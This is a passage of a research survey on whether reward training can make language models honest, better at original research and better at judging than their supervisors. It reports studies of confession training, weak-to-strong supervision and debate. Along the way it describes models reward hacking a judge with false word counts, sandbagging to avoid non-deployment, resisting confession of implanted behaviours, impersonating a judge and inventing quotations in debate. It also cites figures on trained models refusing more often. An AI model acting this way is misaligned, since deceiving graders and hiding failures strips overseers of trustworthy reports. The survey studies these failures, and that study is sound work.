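These experiments can't show whether a model that didn't admit a failure had recognized it. Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't consistently increase admissions, but supplying the first two words of an admission increased them by about 14 points. Part of the difficulty may therefore be starting the admission, though telling a model that it made an error isn't the same as the model recognizing the error itself.

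### Paying for confessions

Rewarding an admission in the main answer creates a conflict, because the same answer also earns reward for looking successful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by having the model write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so if the model cheats and then admits it, it keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns more for the admission.

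OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed cases came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. If that is right, they were errors rather than dishonesty, but deception is difficult to rule out from the outputs alone.

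Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should be the easiest way to satisfy the scorer, even when the scorer doesn't know whether the model misbehaved. Suppose a hard programming task gives the model a 10% chance of passing the tests properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. An honest confession is more likely to succeed than an honest attempt at the task, because a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so. If an honest confession convinces the scorer more than half the time and a false one fools it half the time, honesty earns more. Bottman and Oblomkov make the same kind of comparison, but in theirs the bluff is certain to earn reward and the honest attempt is much harder.

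An OpenAI experiment supports the argument. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and it learned to fool the judge by adding labels such as "(12)" to sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. However, a false word count is easy to check once someone points it out, and many other forms of dishonesty are harder to demonstrate.

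Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the original model often said it was unsure whether it had, while the trained model more often called the behaviour a failure. The change looks more like sharpening than a new ability.

In the test on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Here, by contrast, it appeared to confess less often after confession training than before. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. That omission matters because intent distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

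Confessions also cover only what developers think to ask about. Barak and colleagues compared them with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On many of the tests, a monitor that saw the confession did worse than one that saw the reasoning, though on some the confession helped. The tests were mostly about what had influenced an answer, which confessions weren't designed to report.

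Even a perfect confession doesn't make the main answer honest. In the word-count example, the user still gets a letter with false labels, and only someone who requests the confession learns about them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from answering completely, by putting the reporter in a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model normally behaves, which protects the model's performance but doesn't make the model itself more honest.

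#### False confessions

Training a model to confess more is useful only if its confessions depend on what it did. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been partly true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer case, in which a control model with no implanted trait made a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details depended largely on the question.

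Developers can also train models not to confess. In *AuditBench* (2026), models with implanted hidden behaviours confessed to them less often after being trained to resist questioning, although they still had the behaviours. A confession rate is therefore hard to interpret without a matching test on models, or answers, that have nothing to confess.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't reward honesty in every situation, so it matters whether training in one area improves behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They generated conversations in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution and openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation,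 a user asks about a medical trial that the model had supposedly cited, and a good answer retracts the claim without inventing another source.

The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on only the normal mix, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

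In a stricter version, the 5% contained only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health and declined significantly on one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. A control model trained on the same conversations from all 12 areas but was rewarded for general helpfulness. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the conversations alone weren't responsible for the gains.

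These results contrast sharply with the midtraining experiment described earlier, in which OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI made little difference once models acted as agents. Rewarding good behaviour seems to have broader effects than training on documents about it, although the two studies used different models and tests.

Supporters of the selection view can explain this breadth. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many possible characters and reward strengthens one of them, so training the model to be careful about medicine also makes it more honest about code. But the model may instead have learned what graders tend to approve of, which would also raise its scores on many tests.

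The researchers examined several such explanations, including refusals. The trained model refused in 23.9% of the alignment test cases, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain most of the gain, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused.

It is harder to rule out that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use. The trained model did better on 14 of those, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. If the overall figure is a simple average, the gain on the other 37 tests was about 11.5 points. The difference could arise because real conversations leave less room for improvement, or because the model behaves better when it notices a test.

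Jagadeesh and colleagues also told each model to play a harmful medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The trained model also kept more of its good behaviour after further training on bad medical advice, but here it was compared with a model from before any of this reinforcement learning, so that resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

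### Separating a disposition from an appearance

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Transformer, an AI news outlet, quotes another passage in which OpenAI says it would probably not catch covert sandbagging by the model. More tests of the usual kind won't show whether a model is honest, because one that only aims to look honest also does well on them.

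An experiment could separate the two by varying how likely the model thinks it is that someone will check. Researchers would give it projects with known outcomes, some of which fail, and ask for a report on each. They would tell it the chance d that someone will compare the report with the logs. An honest report of failure earns h, a false report of success earns 1 if nobody checks, and a false report that someone catches earns nothing. A model that only wants reward should lie when

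1 − d > h.

With h at 0.6, it should start lying once the chance of a check falls below 40%, and with h at 0.3, once that chance falls below 70%. An honest model should report failures at the same rate whatever the values of d and h. A model that has only learned to be careful when a situation looks like a test might not follow the formula exactly, but its honesty should still fall when checks seem unlikely.

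The researchers would compare copies of the model that had been trained differently, for example with reward for task success only, with reward for honest reports, or on the health conversations. The copies should report on a kind of project that none of the training covered. If honesty training raises honest reporting as much at d = 0 as at d = 1, it has probably changed the model's disposition. If honest reporting rises only where checks are likely, the model has learned to appear honest.

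Some precautions follow from the earlier results. Each kind of training needs many runs, because Feng and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same recipe. Some of the projects should succeed, so that a model that always reports failure doesn't pass. A probe, recalibrated on cases with known answers, could help show whether the model had detected a failure that it left out of its report.

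The experiment also works only if the model believes what it is told about the checks. A model that suspects every project is a test would report honestly at every value of d, whatever its motive. Researchers can estimate how serious this problem is by training another copy to lie only when it expects no check, and running the same experiment on it. If that copy also looks honest at every value of d, the experiment can't detect the difference it is meant to measure.

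## Whether reward can train original research ability

Developers can't write an example of a discovery before training a model to make one, as they can with an honest report, because nobody has the result yet. Reproducing published experiments without mistakes is useful to researchers, but a model could become excellent at it without finding anything new.

An original result doesn't always need an unprecedented idea, though. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open mathematical problems often combine known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. Originality is a more realistic target for reward if it can come from combining known techniques. Yuan and colleagues' experiments with string functions suggest that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has, which may be nearly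 all that some discoveries require.

### Which parts of research have a grader

Research involves choosing a question, forming hypotheses, running experiments and judging the results. Reward can train a part only if something can score it.

| Part of research | Possible grader | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No direct one; citations or researchers' own choices can stand in | Important questions that other researchers ignore |
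| Forming hypotheses and plans | A checklist taken from a published paper, or an experiment that tests the idea | Good plans unlike the paper's, and ideas that take years to test |
| Running experiments | A program that checks whether the code runs and the score improves | Whether the experiment really tests the hypothesis |
| Judging results | A proof checker in mathematics, expert reviewers elsewhere | Whether a correct result matters |

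Expert reviewers are a noisy source of reward. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers gave the same papers to two committees, and the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Averaging over many papers cancels out random disagreement, but not a preference that most reviewers share, such as one for fashionable topics.

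A proof checker doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

### One rare idea or fifty reliable steps

A discovery needs only one success among many attempts, so a model that has lost coverage could be worse at making discoveries even if its average answer has improved. Suppose a base model finds the key idea for an open problem on average once in 10,000 attempts. In 25,600 attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding the idea at least once. If training makes the idea a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to 2.5%. Training can make the idea rarer while raising the model's scores on ordinary problems. The coverage losses measured in mathematics and on agentic tasks suggest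 this concern is realistic.

Against this, most research projects are long, and one bad step can ruin them. Let a be the chance that an attempt starts from a good idea, and let q be the chance that the model carries out each of m steps correctly. The attempt succeeds with probability

a × qᵐ.

If training raises q from 0.90 to 0.99, it multiplies qᵐ by 1.1ᵐ. For a project with 50 steps, that is a factor of about 117, so training helps unless it makes the good idea more than 117 times rarer. For a project with five steps the factor is only 1.6, and training that halves the frequency of good ideas does more harm than good. Loss of coverage is therefore most costly where a discovery depends on one clever construction that is quick to carry out. (Researchers can often repair a failed step, so the real advantage of reliability is probably smaller than these numbers suggest.)

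Sampling many attempts also helps only if a person or program can recognise the good one. Most of the successful work so far is on problems where a program can check the attempts.

### Training on a single open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for one record-breaking solution. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on one problem at a time, for 50 steps of 512 attempts each. Each run cost around $500.

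They changed ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. Attempts could start from earlier solutions, with a preference for those that had led to good results or that the model had rarely tried. And instead of the average reward, training maximised

log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward and E is the average over the model's answers. As β grows, this depends more and more on the best answers. Average reward is a poor guide to records. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 may be a breakthrough, but a reward proportional to speed makes it worth only 5% more.

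Yuksekgonul and colleagues took one of their tasks from a competition to write fast code for a matrix operation on graphics chips. They removed parts of the method in turn, keeping the number of attempts the same.

| Training | Reuses earlier solutions? | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Favours the best answers | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
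| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the best answers | Yes | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | – | 1,371 |

Training made almost no difference when the model could not reuse its earlier solutions. Most of the improvement came from search, which let an unchanged model build on those solutions. Search alone stayed well behind the best human entry, but search combined with training that favoured the best answers beat that entry. Within this budget, training therefore produced a result that search over the original model's samples did not. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each version, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

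Search accounted for more of the success on a mathematical problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the aim is to prove the lowest possible upper limit on a certain constant. The previous record was 0.380924. The trained model reached 0.380876, but the best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model also broke the record, at 0.380906. That was about three-eighths of the trained model's improvement.

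The trained model did not set a record on another mathematical inequality, and it did not significantly beat the best human entry on a second graphics-chip task. Each time it succeeded, it had learned to solve a single problem. The training was not meant to make the model better at research in general, and the results don't show that it did.

Even training that favours the best answers may abandon a promising direction because its early results are poor. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *CURIO* by adding a curiosity bonus. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, the bonus depends on how badly a second network predicts the model's next internal state. Average results over three runs were better than those from the same training without the bonus on five of six mathematical tasks, and equalled the best known result on the sixth. The programs also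 varied more, although differences in code don't necessarily mean different ideas. These results support the worry that reward alone narrows the search too early.

Neither method can start learning from a conjecture if every attempt to prove it fails and gets the same score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limited their work to problems with a continuous score.

### When the average idea improves but the best does not

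*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that implements a model's research ideas and runs the experiments. An evolutionary search guided by the results, in which a model repeatedly modifies promising ideas, clearly beat the baseline solutions. Reinforcement learning with the results as the reward raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best one, and the models converged on simple ideas.

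*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same pattern. In one setting, the reward for an idea was the accuracy of the model it produced, or zero if the idea failed to run. This could explain why training favoured simple ideas. Suppose a simple idea reaches 50% accuracy and runs successfully 95% of the time, while an ambitious one reaches 70% but runs only half the time. Their average rewards are 0.475 and 0.35, so training favours the simple idea even though the ambitious one gives a better result when it runs. More reliable execution can change which idea training favours. If the system could run the ambitious idea successfully 90% of the time, its average reward would rise to 0.63.

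*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) includes an example that tests judgement about findings like these. A model reads about a system in which reward improved the average idea but not the best, and complex ideas often failed to run. It then has to pick the direction the researchers chose next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective, and GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the system that runs the ideas. Only GPT-OSS 120B's answer counts as correct, because it matches the researchers' choice. But Claude's answer may also have been good, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the objective and it worked on their problems.

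### Rewarding plans and taste

Testing every idea by experiment is slow, and for much of science it is impossible. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, therefore rewarded research plans without carrying them out. They had a language model extract a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. They then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for the goals. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans against the requirements, which the model in training couldn't see.

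For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan from the original model with one from the trained model. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original's. They usually found the trained model's plans sounder but less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36% of the time.

After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model no longer rose with them. The plans had begun to include superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the trained model from step 100 for their main results.

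The requirements also tie the reward to work that already exists. One goal was to find a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. The hidden requirements included a trial-and-error method that was not stated in the goal, so a plan that solved the problem another way would lose points. Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty to the human researchers who set the goals. They also suggest that the training may be "eliciting" an ability the model already had.

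Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to reward the choice of research direction. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it did about as well on papers published after the training period. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders. The smallest model started at 5.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so part of its rise to 61.9% reflects learning to answer consistently.

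Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to reward another model for proposing follow-up ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the model's ideas after training to its ideas before training 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary model with no citation training supplied the reward, the figure was still 73.0%. Learning from citations therefore helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on it.

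Nobody carried out the ideas, so the panel may have preferred ones that only sounded important. Citations can mislead too, because a popular paper can be wrong and an important one may be ignored for years. *TIGER* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce such problems when the reward reflects one researcher's preferences. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored, so that style counts for less. The model being trained also loses reward if it invents a gap in earlier work or presents an expected outcome as an established result. These rules make ideas harder to oversell, but they can't show that an idea is right.

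The main comparisons by Goel and Tong and their colleagues both compare one output from the trained model with one from the original, so they can't distinguish sharpening from expansion. A better comparison would have the grader choose the best of, say, 1,000 ideas from each model. If experts liked the original model's best idea as much as the trained model's, that would point to sharpening.

### Open problems from Erdős

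FrontierMath Erdős comes closer to testing for original results. It is a set of 68 mathematical conjectures that were all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them because a human solution to one would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check.

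The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but the solution cost $405, so it did not count.

Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

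| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Solved within the fixed budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | No |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra found that this is false.

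The total of five is a poor measure of Astra's usual success rate, because the researchers attempted some problems more often and spent more on them. But it shows that repeated attempts can find solutions that a single attempt would probably miss. The failures don't rule out further successes. Three failures on one problem are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%, but all 172 failures put the average rate on those 56 problems below about 1.7%.

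After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and its four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. So Astra could still reach these results in more than one way after training, whatever effect the training had on its coverage overall.

Other attempts have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone. Many came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. We can't compare this total with the result of the fixed-budget run because we don't know how many attempts each solution took.

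These results are original, but they don't show whether reward created the ability to find them. Astra solved problems that GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but the two models may differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning, or both. Separating these causes would require running Astra's base model on the same problems with the same budget and a setup that lets it write Lean and use the tools. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results. The companies also don't disclose enough about training for outsiders to determine whether reward created this ability in frontier models.

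### Whole projects without a proof checker

In the Erdős problems, someone had already chosen the question, and a program checked the answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research with no such program. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

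They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after tests too small to settle much, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

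In a second test of that project, GPT-5.6 Sol, with different software around it, failed in similar ways. The evidence still comes from only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team plans to repeat the work with newer models.

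The agents did best at work that a program can check and worst at deciding what their results meant and when to start again. We would expect this if reward had mostly improved the parts of research that can be graded reliably. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't compare models with different training, so there could be another cause. For example, published papers may teach a model little about when to abandon an approach, because they usually leave out the approaches that failed.

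The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms often matched those of the human experts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether the agents' own reviewer was such a judge, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

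## Whether reward can train judgement better than its supervisors'

Supervisors who use their own verdicts to train an AI to judge better than they do would have to reward it for disagreeing with them whenever they are wrong, but they don't know when they are wrong.

Suppose supervisors answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and reward a model whenever it gives the answer they would have given. A model that is always right earns the reward on 80% of the questions, while a model that predicts what the supervisors will say earns it on all of them. Training therefore favours the second model, whose judgement is no better than the supervisors'. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about training a strong model to match a weak one, where the best possible result is the weak model itself or something derived from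 it.

A model that imitates its supervisors' judgements gets more reward than one that is always right only if it can predict their mistakes. If the mistakes are random, no model can predict them, and the model that is always right gets as much reward as any model can. The danger comes from systematic mistakes, which a capable model can learn to predict.

Researchers hope to train judgement better than the supervisors' in one of two ways. A pretrained model may already have better judgement than its supervisors, in which case sharpening could bring it out. Alternatively, developers could strengthen the grader, either with help from other models or by waiting until events show which answers were right.

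### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

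(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

When a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older model, supervised GPT-4 on a set of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the largest student and the smallest teacher, this raised recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it didn't help in every setting.

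Their explanation is that the strong model already represents the right concept and the labels only have to show it which concept to use. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which fits this explanation. But when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why people supervising a superhuman model could have a harder time. Pretraining text contains many human-level answers, which may have made human-level ability unusually easy to bring out. It also contains many human mistakes, so human supervisors may be easier for a model to imitate than a small model was for GPT-4.

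Later methods have recovered more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak teacher's activations whether each of its labels was right, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be right. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, students trained on these labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct labels in five of eight comparisons, and better in one.

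In their mathematics experiment, a teacher that solved about 4% of the test problems raised a larger student's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for correct labels. But randomly chosen labels from the same teacher raised it to 19.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the trustworthy labels. Random rewards similarly improved Qwen's mathematics scores. The method also needs correct labels for a similar task, so supervisors must already be able to check answers to something close to the task they can't judge. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

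Training a student to judge preferences better than its teacher remains difficult. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students to predict preferences from a weaker model's labels and tested them on other datasets about the same quality, such as harmlessness. Students that beat their teacher on the original dataset sometimes did worse than the teacher on another, so a student can look better than its supervisors on the data they check and be worse on other data. Keeping the student's internal representations close to their pretrained state usually helped, but one student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on a second dataset.

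*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a strong model can learn from a weak one. It assumes that the strong model learned the relevant features during pretraining, so it doesn't explain how a model could acquire judgement that depends on features it hadn't already learned.

### Labels without a teacher

If good judgement is already in the model, a weak teacher may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label a set of claims as true or false with no outside labels at all. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

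score = α × (sum of log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The constant α balances the two parts. The log-probabilities are high when the model can easily predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. Simple rules define the contradictions, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. Without these rules, the search can end up giving every claim the same label. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the result.

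| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from ordinary annotators) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

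People who attempted the blog task were right only about 60% of the time. A model trained on their labels would have learned from judges far worse than itself, but training it on its own labels worked nearly as well as training it on correct ones. This is good evidence that a model can have better judgement than its supervisors and that training can bring out that judgement without their help.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When scored by another of Anthropic's reward models, the assistant did about as well on average as one trained with the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

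The method failed on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no reason to connect good poetry with the sun, and its labels were no better than chance. Developers can't use consistency to teach a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the question.

### How a consistent falsehood passes

A set of labels can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Take 100 claims arranged in 50 contradictory pairs, and two ways of labelling them, one by what is true and one by what most people believe. Both mark exactly one claim in each pair as true, so neither contains a contradiction. Now suppose the model can predict each label from the others with probability 0.90 when they follow the truth and 0.95 when they follow popular belief. The sums of the log-probabilities are

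100 × ln 0.90 ≈ −10.5 and 100 × ln 0.95 ≈ −5.1.

Popular belief scores higher for any positive α. The search favours the concept the model can apply most easily, which may not be truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this failure in practice. They tested several kinds of probe and, in place of Wen and colleagues' full search, a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect, and a change of tense had almost none, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

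In another test, the researchers used the methods to label statements by politicians and commentators as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about arithmetic. Training on easy questions with known answers didn't reliably fix these problems.

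Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that a general version of this kind of training succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. If a model has absorbed a widespread misconception, making its answers more consistent may only reinforce that misconception.

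### Giving the judge a critic

Debate is meant to improve the grader. One model proposes an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone can confirm it once the other model points it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its own answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In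 the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

In training, the judge's verdicts also have to stay reliable while the model learns to win favourable ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a smaller, fixed judge. The same model played solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each mathematics problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

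Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Solver's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
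| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so the solver surpassed its supervisor in every case. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The stability matters more than these two points, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

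Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the solver lost, so it stopped conceding and started quibbling over wording. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, which is another example of the payoff threshold for bluffing. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers think debate training will teach models to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

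They also trained the critic separately, using correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, so its difficulty was in getting the judge to agree. All of this work was in mathematics, where a critic can point to a particular bad step. A dispute over values or a research direction may offer nothing so definite.

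### Letting events decide

For forecasts, developers can wait and see who was right. They ask a model for the probability of an event and later penalise it with the Brier score, the squared error used earlier to reward stated confidence. If the event's real chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, but better judgement reduces the second term. The formula doesn't include the supervisors' opinions, so the reward can keep improving a model's judgement even after it is better than theirs.

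However, a single event contains little information. If the real chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores only 0.01 better on average than one of 60%, while luck changes the difference by about 0.09 from one question to the next. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Some important kinds of question, such as those about the long-term effects of a new technology, have few historical examples.

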